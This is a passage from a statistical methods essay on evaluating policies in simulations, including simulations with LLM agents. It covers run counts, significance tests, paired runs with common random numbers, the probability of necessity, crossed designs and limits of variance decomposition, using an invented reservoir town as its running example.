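n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, called 80% *power*.

| True risks to tell apart | Runs needed per policy, roughly |
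|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 70% and 60% | 354 |
| 5% and 1% | 282 |

These are minimums because Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. For the first row, it needs about 28 runs of each policy. With 20 of each, it would give p below 0.05 only about 60% of the time, so the evaluator of the reservoir town was slightly lucky to get a clear result.

Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of single AI agents, where detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about nine runs per agent and detecting one point took 36. Those numbers are smaller than the ones in the table because each run there produces a percentage score, which varies much less than a single yes-or-no result. An evaluator can gain the same advantage by recording the lowest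 water level in each run as well as whether the reservoir ran dry, provided the town cares about the level.

*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) instead proposes adding runs until the variance of the outcome stabilizes or, when comparing two groups, until the variance of the difference does. This is useful when nobody can guess the risks beforehand. It is dangerous when disasters are rare, though, because a policy that has not failed in its first ten runs has an observed variance of zero, which looks stable. The evaluator also should not keep adding runs until p falls below 0.05, because even two identical policies will eventually produce a p-value that low if the evaluator checks often enough.

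The number of runs also limits how low a p-value an experiment can produce. With three runs per policy, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. Even if every run under one policy beats every run under the other, an exact two-sided test cannot give p below 2/20 = 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out about part of their own data. With five runs per policy, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs, and the minimum is 2/252 ≈ 0.0079.

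The constitutional governance study reached that minimum p-value. De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated their experiment with five seeds per mode, and all five governed runs beat all five unconstrained ones on the combined score and on autonomy, integrity and fairness. But they compared five measures across three pairs of modes, making 15 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0033, which no result from five seeds per mode could meet. With six seeds per mode, the minimum would have been 0.0022, and perfect separation would have passed.

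So the failure to pass results from the design and does not show that the modes perform equally. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.650, far apart compared with the variation between seeds. Some of that gap is built into the program, because it calculates autonomy by a formula that falls as agents' exposure to persuasion rises, and the governed mode multiplies every dose of persuasion by 0.7. The governed mode's small lead over the naive filter had a raw p of 0.22, so the data do not establish the paper's claim that filtering alone is insufficient.

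A finding of no difference also needs enough runs to support it. Tomašević and colleagues calculated that comparing 30 simulated months with 30 real ones, at their stricter 1% threshold, would reliably detect only differences of about 0.91 standard deviations or more. The simulated and real forums had overlapping intervals for the number of users, but the comparison had only a 2% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so the overlap is weak evidence that the simulation matches the forum.

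Many published simulations fall short of even these numbers. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 of them and could not determine the number of runs in 37% of cases. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which simulates a collapsing commons, uses five seeds for each combination of model and rules and rightly calls the results descriptive. One of its populations passed the main test in four of five runs, a success rate of 80% with a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%.

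### When no run ends badly

Suppose a new policy keeps water in the reservoir in all 20 of its runs. If its true risk of a dry year is r, the chance of 20 good years in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance is 36% if r is 5%, 12% if r is 10%, and 5% if r is about 14%. Twenty good runs therefore rule out a risk as high as the overseer's 70% or the fixed rule's 30%, but not a risk of one dry year in ten.

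By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk of failure is about 3/n after n runs without a failure. The limit is 5% after 60 clean runs and 1% after about 300. A single failure raises it considerably. The best policy found in the reservoir town failed once in 20 runs, and the Wilson interval for its failure risk extends from 1% to 24%.

These limits apply only to the conditions the runs sampled. If the program never generates two dry winters in a row, 300 clean runs provide no information about how the policy would handle them.

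## Comparing policies under the same random events

If the overseer and the fixed rule each face their own 20 years of random weather, the overseer may fail more often partly because it faced more droughts. An evaluator can remove this source of error with *paired runs*, in which two policies face the same random events. The first run under the overseer has the same households, starting water level and weekly rainfall as the first run under the fixed rule, and the evaluator looks at the difference within each pair. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

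### How much pairing can help

Let Y₁ be the outcome of a run under the overseer and Y₀ the outcome under the fixed rule, counting a dry reservoir as 1 and anything else as 0. With n runs of each policy, the estimated effect is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀. An average of n independent runs has a variance of Var(Y)/n. If the two sets of runs have nothing to do with each other, their variances add up:

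Var(separate) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀)] / n.

With paired runs, the estimate is the average of n differences, Y₁ − Y₀, one from each pair. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

Var(paired) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n.

Pairing therefore lowers the variance by 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)/n. The covariance is positive when years that are bad for one policy tend to be bad for the other. For example, a drought lowers both reservoirs, and most of that drop cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. Pairing does not change the expected size of the effect.

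If the two policies' outcomes have equal variances and a correlation of ρ under the same random events, the variance of their estimated difference is (1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent events. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed for a given precision, and 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured these correlations in a simulated economy. A government set taxes for 100 households, which decided how much to work and save. The government and the households all learned by trial and error. Sharma compared governments that could also pay every household a basic income with governments that could not. For each of three objectives (raising output, reducing inequality, or both together), both kinds of government ran on the same 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs per objective.

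For output per person and wealth inequality, five of the six correlations between paired outcomes were above 0.9. The exception was 0.681, for wealth inequality when the government's objective was output alone. With the combined objective, the basic income changed the wealth Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one household owns everything, by −0.039. Sharma calculated the 95% interval for this change in two ways from the same 44 runs. The interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired, and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when they were treated as independent. The second interval is 4.6 times as wide, so it would take about 20 times as many independent runs to match the first.

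According to Sharma, the correlations were high because each seed led the government's training toward one of a few broad tax regimes, and adding the basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. Under the combined objective, the change in output per person from adding the basic income was typically only about 6% as large as the variation between seeds. The seed controlled both the training and the events, so each pair compares two governments that learned separately. The result describes the effect of training a government with an additional power, and an evaluator could not use it to judge the decisions of a single trained overseer.

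More precise estimates still need careful reading. Sharma writes that wealth and income inequality both fell under the two objectives that included inequality. But when inequality was the only objective, the estimated change in the income Gini was +0.002, with a paired interval of −0.021 to 0.026, which is no evidence that income inequality fell.

Pairing doesn't improve precision when the two policies' outcomes are uncorrelated, and it reduces precision when they are negatively correlated. Suppose the fixed rule fails in years with dry springs, while the overseer fails in years with wet ones because it sets generous quotas after early rain. Using the same years for both would then make the difference between their results vary more, so separate runs would give a more precise estimate. The correlation can also differ between outcomes in the same runs, as it did in Sharma's, so the evaluator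 should check it for the outcome that matters.

### The reservoir town on 20 shared seeds

Suppose the overseer's 20 runs in the invented reservoir town used the same 20 seeds as the fixed rule's 20 runs, and each seed produced the same random events under both policies.

| | Dry under the fixed rule | Not dry under the fixed rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry under the overseer** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
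| **Not dry under the overseer** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The totals are the familiar 14 and 6, but the table adds information that they do not contain. On 12 seeds both policies had the same outcome, so those seeds cannot show which policy is worse. On the other eight, the reservoir ran dry only under the overseer. If the policies were equally risky, each of these eight seeds would have been as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of all eight going the same way, in either direction, is

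2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078.

This is the exact form of *McNemar's test* for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairs, gave 0.026 for the same totals.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for both policies. Both reservoirs ran dry together on 30% of seeds. If the outcomes were independent, this would happen on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of seeds, so the covariance is 0.09. By using the same seeds for both policies, the town reduced the variance of the estimated difference from 0.42/20 to 0.24/20, and its standard error from 14.5 percentage points to 11.

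That is a modest gain, even though the pairing worked about as well as it could. The reservoir emptied under the overseer on every seed where it emptied under the fixed rule, and the resulting correlation of 0.43 is the highest possible with failure rates of 70% and 30%. When two policies have very different effects, their outcomes have to differ on many seeds.

Pairing helps more when the difference between policies is small. Telling a 70% risk from a 60% risk took about 354 separate runs of each policy. If every seed that ran dry under the lower-risk policy also ran dry under the higher-risk one, the outcomes would differ on only 10% of seeds, and about 71 shared seeds would be enough by the same rough formula.

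### The probability of necessity

The pairs also settle something that failure rates alone left open: how many of the overseer's dry reservoirs would have survived under the fixed rule. That share is the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | Y₁ = 1).

In the table, the overseer emptied 14 reservoirs, and eight of them survived under the fixed rule, so PN is 8/14, or 0.57. The formula based on failure rates gives the same number, (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.57. To see why, let a be the number of seeds that are dry under both policies, b the number dry only under the overseer and c the number dry only under the fixed rule. Then p₁ = (a + b)/n and p₀ = (a + c)/n, so

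(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (b − c)/(a + b).

The true share is b/(a + b), and the two are equal only when c is zero.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls the formula's two assumptions *exogeneity* and *monotonicity*. Running both policies on every seed guarantees exogeneity, because conditions in the town then cannot influence which policy is in charge. Monotonicity means that c is zero. Without it, the failure rates only give bounds on PN, which are 0.57 and 1 for rates of 70% and 30%.

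If the table had instead shown four seeds dry under both policies, ten under the overseer only and two under the fixed rule only, the failure rates would be the same, but the true share would be 10 of 14, or 71%. Distinguishing these two towns therefore requires comparing the policies' outcomes seed by seed.

Twenty seeds leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval for eight in 14 (57%) is 33% to 79%. The zero in 20 for the other cell is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the table supports monotonicity but does not prove it. The 57% is useful to an evaluator who knows only that a reservoir ran dry under the overseer. An evaluator who has both runs for that seed can look up whether the reservoir survived under the fixed rule.

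This ratio has been influential outside AI. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury, and Tian and Pearl show that doubling the risk makes the probability of necessity (PN) at least 50% if there is no confounding. Climate scientists call the ratio the fraction of attributable risk. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) shows that it equals PN under the same two assumptions and applies it to the 2003 European heatwave.

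Hannart and colleagues define the event as a summer more than 1.6°C above normal, and take its chance in any one year to be 0.008 with human influence on the climate and 0.0008 without it. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9. The probability of sufficiency, the chance that human influence would have produced such a summer in a year that would not otherwise have had one, is only 0.0072. If the event is instead at least one such summer in 200 years, both probabilities are about 0.8. The 0.9 is an illustration rather than a firm measurement, because they chose the two rates from wide ranges of once in 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it.

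Hannart and colleagues defend monotonicity on physical grounds. It would fail only if some conditions produced a heatwave without the added greenhouse gases but not with them, and they consider this unrealistic for many kinds of event. An evaluator of an overseer can't use that argument, because an overseer makes 52 decisions a year, some stricter than the fixed rule's and some looser, and so could easily ruin some towns and save others.

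### Why reusing a seed is not enough

Counting pairs makes sense only if both runs in a pair had the same random events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why starting both runs from the same seed often doesn't ensure this. A standard generator produces a fixed list of numbers from a seed, and the program takes the next number on the list whenever it needs one. Two runs with the same seed have the same list, but they use it in the same way only as long as they draw numbers in the same order and for the same purposes.

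In their example, a program simulates infections in a group of people. Without a vaccine, the first number on the list infects person 1, the second sets the length of person 1's incubation period, and the third determines whether person 2 becomes infected. Then the researcher vaccinates person 1. The same first number now leaves person 1 healthy, so the program skips the incubation period and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2's outcome may change even though, in the model, person 1's infection has no effect on person 2 that day. If I₁ is 1 when person 1 is infected and 0 otherwise, the position on the list of person 2's number is

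K₂ = 2 + I₁.

The program therefore contains a causal path from person 1 to person 2 that the scientific model does not.

The same thing could happen in the reservoir town if the program draws a random number every time a household appeals against its quota. Suppose that in week 3 the overseer's generous quota leads to no appeals, while the fixed rule's strict quota leads to four. The two runs are then four places apart on the list of random numbers, so the rain in week 4 differs between them. If the reservoir later runs dry only under the overseer, the quotas may be responsible, or the fixed rule's town may have had a storm that the overseer's town did not.

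Misaligned random numbers do not bias the average effect because, as Buffalo and colleagues point out, each policy's runs are still a fair sample of what can happen under that policy. But they make the estimate less precise and claims about any particular pair less reliable. If the misalignment made the paired runs effectively independent, then on average 9.8 of the 20 seeds would be dry under the overseer only, 1.8 under the fixed rule only, and 4.2 under both. The evaluator would calculate a probability of necessity of 9.8/14, or 70%, instead of 57%. On about two seeds, the fixed rule would appear to have emptied a reservoir that the overseer would have saved.

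Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found such false reversals in models of disease. They simulated a voluntary circumcision program, which lowers men's risk of catching HIV, 500 times with a five-year extension and 500 times without it. When paired runs shared a seed but used an ordinary random number generator, the extension appeared to cause additional infections in a significant number of pairs. Very few such pairs remained after they aligned the random numbers event by event. Those may be real, because preventing one infection can lead to others through a chain of events.

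Aligning the random numbers also reduced the number of simulations needed, but the reduction shrank as the two histories diverged. To estimate the infections averted over five years, Klein and colleagues needed 24 times fewer simulations than with shared seeds alone. They needed 2.3 times fewer over 20 years and 1.4 times fewer over 50 years. In a model of women bleeding after childbirth, the reduction for estimating maternal deaths was 38-fold when a preventive treatment reached 10% of women and threefold when it reached 90%. The overseer in the reservoir town changes every household's quota every week, which is a large intervention, so the reduction there is likely to be closer to the bottom of these ranges.

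### Giving each event its own number

Buffalo and colleagues call the property that a program needs *execution invariance*. A program has it if every event that occurs in both runs of a pair receives the same random number in both, whatever happened earlier. In symbols,

Uₑ = g(s, idₑ),

where s is the seed, idₑ is a label for event e, and g is a function that always returns the same number for the same seed and label.

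A program can keep random events the same across policies by using *event-keyed random numbers*. It calculates each number from the seed and a label such as "rain, week 4" or "appeal, household 12, week 3", rather than taking the next number on a list. Each number is therefore independent of which others the program has already calculated. If household 12 never appeals, the program never calculates that number, and the rain in week 4 stays the same. An older solution gives each type of event its own list. Extra appeals then don't change the rain, but they still change the numbers used for later appeals.

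The label for a household's appeal has to include the week, or the household will get the same random number all year. It must not include anything the policies can change, such as the water level, because the same event would then get different random numbers under the two policies. If new households can arrive, the program cannot label them by order of arrival, because one extra arrival would change the label of every later household. Buffalo and colleagues suggest labeling a child by its parent and birth order.

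Someone also has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient with a clinic appointment who sees an infectious health worker in one run and an equally infectious colleague in the other, because the first worker is absent. If the random number is assigned to the appointment, both runs share it, and the evaluator can ask whether this patient would have been infected in the other run. If it is assigned to the particular pairing of patient and worker, the second encounter has no counterpart in the first run, and the question has no answer for that patient. Either choice is coherent, and no program can make it automatically. The same choice would arise in the reservoir town if the quotas affected which neighbors met and talked about hoarding.

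A *placebo test* can reveal misaligned random numbers. The evaluator adds something that uses random numbers but changes nothing in the simulated world, such as a vaccine with no effect. In the reservoir town, this could be a copy of the fixed rule that tosses a coin every week and ignores the result. Both versions set identical quotas, so the two histories should match exactly on each seed. If they differ, the program lacks execution invariance. A match is weaker evidence, because the placebo causes no new appeals, shortages or arrivals, so the test can miss a fault in code that runs only when the quotas differ.

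### What stays random when the agents are language models

Event-keyed numbers cover everything that the simulation program draws for itself, including the rain, the starting conditions and the order of turns, but not the words of a language model that runs on another company's servers. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) describes a simulated market whose agents use a hosted model with no sampling seed, so every run is different. The provider can also replace the model behind the same name, so two halves of a pair run on different days may not involve the same agents. *ERRAND* (2026), on memory in AI agents, similarly reports that the seed in its experiments reproduces the simulated world, while the sampling on the servers remains random.

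*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) found that sharing a seed can do little to reduce random variation in a conversation. It compared versions of an agent that talks with a simulated user, giving both versions the same tasks and seeds. Over 18 comparisons, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.34 to 0.55. Within individual tasks, however, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.07, about what independent runs would give. The simulated user's first message differed in 59% of same-seed pairs, even though the temperature was 0. Sharing the tasks removed the variation between easy and hard tasks from the comparison, but sharing the seeds removed nothing further. Similarly, in the reservoir town, using the same dry and wet years for each policy would help the evaluator, but passing the same seed to the households' language model might not.

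Paired runs can still be useful in these conditions if the effect is large. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets with 15 language-model traders and varied the wording of a company's layoff announcement. The seeds fixed each trader's cash, shares, instructions and place in the order of turns, but not the models' sampling, so two paired markets could already differ before the announcement. An announcement that explained the layoffs' consequences and described other traders' reactions led to more trading than a factual one in 26 of 30 pairs and to less in three. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore treat their results as differences between markets with matched starting conditions and some remaining sampling noise, rather than as exact counterfactuals.

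The leftover noise limits what pairing can do. Let W stand for everything the two runs share, and let r₁(W) and r₀(W) be the risks of a dry reservoir in that world under the overseer and the fixed rule. If the models' words are independent between the two runs once W is fixed, the covariance that pairing can remove is only

Cov(Y₁, Y₀) = Cov(r₁(W), r₀(W)).

Sharing only the weather between runs removes close to as much noise as full pairing if the weather largely determines the outcome, but close to none if the outcome depends mostly on whether a few households happen to start a panic. The evaluator can reduce the remaining noise by running each policy several times in each shared world and comparing the averages. An evaluator who controls the models can also share their sampling noise across policies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis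 and colleagues, 2025) found that this needs up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling when the models are similar.

Leftover noise also affects the meaning of the probability of necessity. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study systems in which some randomness remains after every cause is fixed. In such a system, the outcome under the other policy is a fresh draw from the risk in that world, so

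PN = E[r₁(W)(1 − r₀(W))] / E[r₁(W)],

where E is the average over worlds. If every world carried the same risks, this would reduce to 1 − p₀, or 70% for the overseer against the fixed rule. That is the same 70% that came from scrambled seeds, but there it was an error, because the rain that fell in a given year would have fallen under either policy. It is the right answer only if nothing about the run, apart from the policy, would have carried over to the other one. With failure rates of 70% and 30%, and worlds that tend to be bad for both policies or for neither, the answer lies between 57% and 70%.

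The evaluator can estimate the leftover noise by running the overseer a second time on the same 20 seeds, with the same rain and starting conditions, and counting the seeds on which the outcome changes. If none change, the eight seeds on which the overseer and the fixed rule had different outcomes are good evidence of the policy's effect in those eight runs. If six change, some of the eight probably differed only because the models' wording varied between runs.

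## Testing whether the world would have produced the outcome anyway

In the invented town, the reservoir ran dry on 14 of 20 seeds under the overseer and on six under the fixed rule. Rainfall varied between seeds, but suppose it stayed within the valley's normal range every year. The evaluator then cannot tell how the policies would compare in a drought, when the reservoir might run dry under either policy, or in a wet year, when almost any quotas might keep it from running dry.

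To find out, the evaluator can use a *crossed design*, running every policy in every version of the world. Each combination of a policy and a world is a *cell*, and each cell needs several runs because its outcomes vary by chance. Two policies and three kinds of year make six cells. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below are the town's true rates, not estimates from a few runs.

| Rainfall | Dry under the overseer | Dry under the fixed rule | Risk the overseer adds |
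|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 30% | 40 percentage points |
| Wet | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Drought | 100% | 90% | 10 percentage points |

In a drought, nine reservoirs in ten would run dry under the fixed rule too. If the overseer's reservoir runs dry in a drought, the formula 1 − p₀/p₁, which again assumes monotonicity, gives only a 10% chance that the fixed rule would have saved it, compared with 57% in a normal year and zero in a wet one. Pooling the three kinds of year would give 28%, which is wrong for all of them.

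Even the drought figures don't prove that any overseer would have failed, because the fixed rule is only one possible policy. The evaluator should also repeat the policy search on drought years, since a policy tuned to normal rain may do badly in a drought, and then run the best policy found. If that policy also fails almost every time, the drought is a good explanation for the failure. If it saves half the reservoirs, the overseer missed a real chance to prevent the failure, even though the overseer did little worse than the fixed rule.

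When the effect of a policy depends on the world, statisticians say that the two *interact*. The evaluator can measure an interaction as a difference between differences. Between normal and wet years, it is

(0.7 − 0.3) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.4.

*Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses the variance of this kind of contrast as its general measure of how much an interaction explains.

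An evaluator who changes only one thing at a time will miss interactions. If the baseline is the overseer in a normal year, switching to the fixed rule lowers the risk of failure by 40 points, and switching to a drought raises it by 30. Adding both changes to the baseline gives a 60% risk of failure for the fixed rule in a drought, but the true risk is 90%.

Interactions also take more runs to detect, because the estimate includes noise from four cells instead of two. By the rough formula for comparing two rates, detecting the overseer's effect in normal years takes about 21 runs per cell, while detecting that the effect is smaller in a drought takes about 45. With 20 runs per cell, the reservoir would typically run dry in all 20 drought runs of one cell and 18 of the other. Fisher's test would give p ≈ 0.49, so the evaluator could not tell whether the overseer made the drought any worse.

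### Which features of the world to vary

For this purpose, the world includes everything the overseer has to deal with: the valley, the households and the program that connects them.

Water is the obvious feature to vary. The evaluator can change the reservoir's starting level, the inflow, the number of households and the timing of a shock. A dry month at the start of the year leaves the overseer time to recover, while a dry December may come when the reservoir is already low.

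The households' language models also affect the outcome, so the evaluator should vary them separately from the overseer's. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for a chain of three AI agents that filter, generate and judge research ideas, covering all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the three roles. Testing every assignment of two models to the overseer and household roles would take four versions of the town. The results would show whether a town does badly because the overseer's model sets poor quotas or because the households' model is harder to govern.

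The households' prompts need particular care because they can determine the outcome in advance. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a simulation of fake news whose prompts told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias." If the reservoir town's prompts told households to worry about shortages and store water, the reservoir might run dry under every policy. A crossed design would then correctly show that the quotas made no difference, but only because the evaluator's prompts had caused the reservoir to run dry.

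Varying the overseer's powers helps to separate poor judgment from lack of authority. If the reservoir runs dry under every policy when the overseer can only recommend quotas, but survives under some policies when it can enforce those quotas, the lack of enforcement power explains the outcome better than the weather does.

That leaves features of the program itself, such as how many weeks a household remembers, who draws water first and how the prompts describe the situation. Li and Tao argue that the order and timing of actions are part of the model, not just engineering details. Many programs let agents act one after another in a fixed loop, whereas people act at different times and may receive several pieces of news between decisions.

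Crossing all of these features soon takes too many runs. Seven features with two settings each, under two policies, make 256 cells, or 5,120 runs at 20 per cell. Drawing the settings at random for each run requires fewer. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated social networks, with 595 runs spread over 1,024 possible combinations of settings for seven features. This is enough to estimate the average effect of each feature and of some pairs, but it gives little information about any particular combination, since many never ran. An evaluator comparing policies can draw worlds in the same way, as long as every policy runs in every world drawn.

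### Dividing up the variance

Researchers often summarize a crossed design with *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in outcomes among the factors. Biologists use it to assess how much of the variation in a trait, such as the height of plants in a field, is due to genes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

For the town, we give the six cells equal weight and count a dry reservoir as 1, as before. The average rate over all cells is p̄ = 0.517, so the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄) = 0.2497, and it has four parts.

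- Policy. The overseer's average over the three kinds of year is 0.600 and the fixed rule's is 0.433. Each is 0.083 away from p̄, and 0.083² = 0.0069.
- World. The averages for normal, wet and drought years are 0.500, 0.100 and 0.950. Their average squared distance from p̄ is (0.017² + 0.417² + 0.433²)/3 = 0.1206.
- Interaction. On average the overseer adds 16.7 points of risk, but it actually adds 40, 0 and 10. Half of each gap falls on each policy, which gives (0.117² + 0.083² + 0.033²)/3 = 0.0072.
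- Chance. Within a cell the variance is p(1 − p), and the average over the six cells is 0.1150.

As shares of the total, these are about 3% for policy, 48% for world, 3% for interaction and 46% for chance. An evaluator with 20 runs per cell would slightly overestimate the first three shares, because noise in the estimated rates looks like real differences between cells.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues calculated shares of this kind for their social networks and concluded that the agents' underlying language model was the most important setting, but their figures support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The model had the largest share for two of the four measures they report. It explained 26.6% of the variance in how easily a classifier could recognize the text as AI-written, while whether agents could see their own survey answers explained 26.4%. The model also had the largest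 share for how much consensus changed, but it explained only 9% of that variance. The number of agents explained the most variance in how often agents changed their opinions, although the researchers attribute this mostly to how they surveyed the agents.

In the same experiment, the effect of letting agents see their earlier survey answers clearly depended on the model. When agents running on a version of Qwen could not see those answers, consensus fell by 0.107 on average, but when they could, it fell by only 0.004. For agents running on a model called Minitaur, it fell by 0.095 in both cases, so an average over the models would not describe either one.

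### Why a share of variance is not a share of responsibility

In a normal year, replacing the fixed rule with this overseer more than doubles the risk of a dry reservoir. A report that the overseer's policy explains 3% of the variance would make the overseer look nearly harmless despite this increase.

The policy's share is small partly because of the mix of worlds in the experiment. If the evaluator had run only normal years, the total variance would be 0.25 and the policy's part would be 0.2² = 0.04, or 16%, with chance accounting for the rest. If 80% of the runs were normal years, 10% wet years and 10% droughts, the policy's share would be 11% and the world's 14%. The overseer behaves identically in all three calculations. The policy's share would also shrink if the evaluator compared the policy with a very similar one, because the small difference between the two would explain little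 of the variance.

Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in a 1974 paper. The variance due to the environment depends on which genes are common in the population, and the variance due to genes depends on which environments are common. A small genetic share of the variance may mean either that genes have little effect on the trait or that the population is genetically uniform, and the calculation cannot distinguish between the two.

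He also warned against reading a cause's share of the variance as the amount that would disappear if one removed the cause. Rainfall accounts for 48% of the variance in the town, but making every year's rainfall normal would raise the variance slightly, from 0.2497 to 0.25, because outcomes are less predictable in normal years than in wet years or droughts.

Changing a cause can still have a large effect even if its share of the variation is small. Lewontin's example is inherited metabolic disorders, where a trait may vary entirely because of genes in one population and still respond completely to a simple change in the environment. He recommended studying what biologists call the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The town's table of six dry-out rates is the equivalent for policies and weather, and it is more useful than the four percentages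 calculated from it.

The choice of conditions can greatly affect an experiment's results. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran social networks whose agents used different language models. An agent's model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments per post when each network contained two models, and 31.7% when it contained four. But leaving out the two-model networks that included Magistral, an unpopular model, raised the two-model figure to 25.2%. Every four-model network contained both Magistral and the most popular model, so some of the increase from two models to four may come from which models were present rather than how many.

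The philosopher Robert Northcott proposes measuring the strength of a cause directly. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines it as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative and W is the background conditions. In his invented example, a farmer grows three breeds of plant with three fertilizers. Analysis of variance gives fertilizer 36 times the weight of breed. But if the farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilizers or a complete switch to the best breed, the fertilizer would add 3 units of height and the breed 5. The farmer should buy the new breed.

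By this measure, the overseer's policy outperforms the fixed rule by 40 points in a normal year and 10 in a drought, and matches it in a wet year. A town council can't control the weather, so it needs these figures to decide whether to replace the overseer.

Unlike Lewontin, Northcott thinks we can say how much each of two interacting causes contributed to a single result, as long as we name the alternative to each cause. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the amounts Northcott allows need not add up to the result. For example, compared with a normal year, a drought adds 30 points of risk under the overseer and 60 under the fixed rule. Both figures are correct for the specific comparisons they describe, but neither is the drought's share of the blame.

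### When the wording of a persona changes the outcome

Some features of a simulated town don't represent anything in a real town and exist only because someone had to write a program. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details can matter. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player scored 0.

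Ye and colleagues gave every player the persona of a strategic participant trying to maximize its long-term payoff, written as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The wording differed slightly between formats, but the content was the same. In 30 runs per condition, copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list, a drop of 75.2 points (95% interval: 62.0 to 88.3).

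Each model also played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move, so that the effect of interaction could be seen. The table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate moved when the persona changed from a paragraph to another format. For the simple programs, it shows the average size of the change across all four, regardless of direction.

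| Model | List, against programs | List, against a copy | Table, against programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

In three model families, interaction between copies amplified the effect of changing the format from a paragraph to a list. In DeepSeek, interaction weakened the effect. The paper's main text emphasizes this result, but the pattern was different for the change from a paragraph to a table. Interaction weakened the effect of that change in GPT-5.2 and Claude, amplified it in Gemini and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against simple programs would have concluded that the table was the riskier format, even though changing to a table made almost no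 difference when two copies interacted.

A simpler explanation also accounts for part of the amplification: both players' personas changed in a game between copies, but only one player's changed in a game against a program. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of feedback between players with the effect of changing two personas instead of one.

In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. When their personas were rewritten from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but whom they responded to changed. By the fifteenth round, an index of how much agents engaged with others of the same opinion (maximum 1) was 0.194 lower with prose than with bullets. The rewriting had no significant effect on this index for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

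Ye and colleagues recommend deciding whether each feature of a simulation corresponds to something real in the situation it represents. If a result depends on a feature that does, the claim holds only under some conditions. For example, the overseer is riskier than the fixed rule in normal years but not in wet ones, which is useful to know about the overseer. If the result changes because the households' personas are in bullet points, the change comes from how the program was written. Some features could be either kind, such as the order in which households draw water, which is real in a valley where some of them live upstream but arbitrary if the program simply goes through a list.

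These experiments measured how far a design choice moves an outcome, but an evaluator of an overseer needs to know whether the choice changes the gap between two policies. If bulleted personas raised the dry-out rates under the two policies from 70% and 30% to 95% and 55%, the overseer would still add 40 points. If they raised both rates to 95%, the gap would disappear. To show which of these happens, an experiment must test each persona wording under each policy.

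### How far robustness tests can settle the matter

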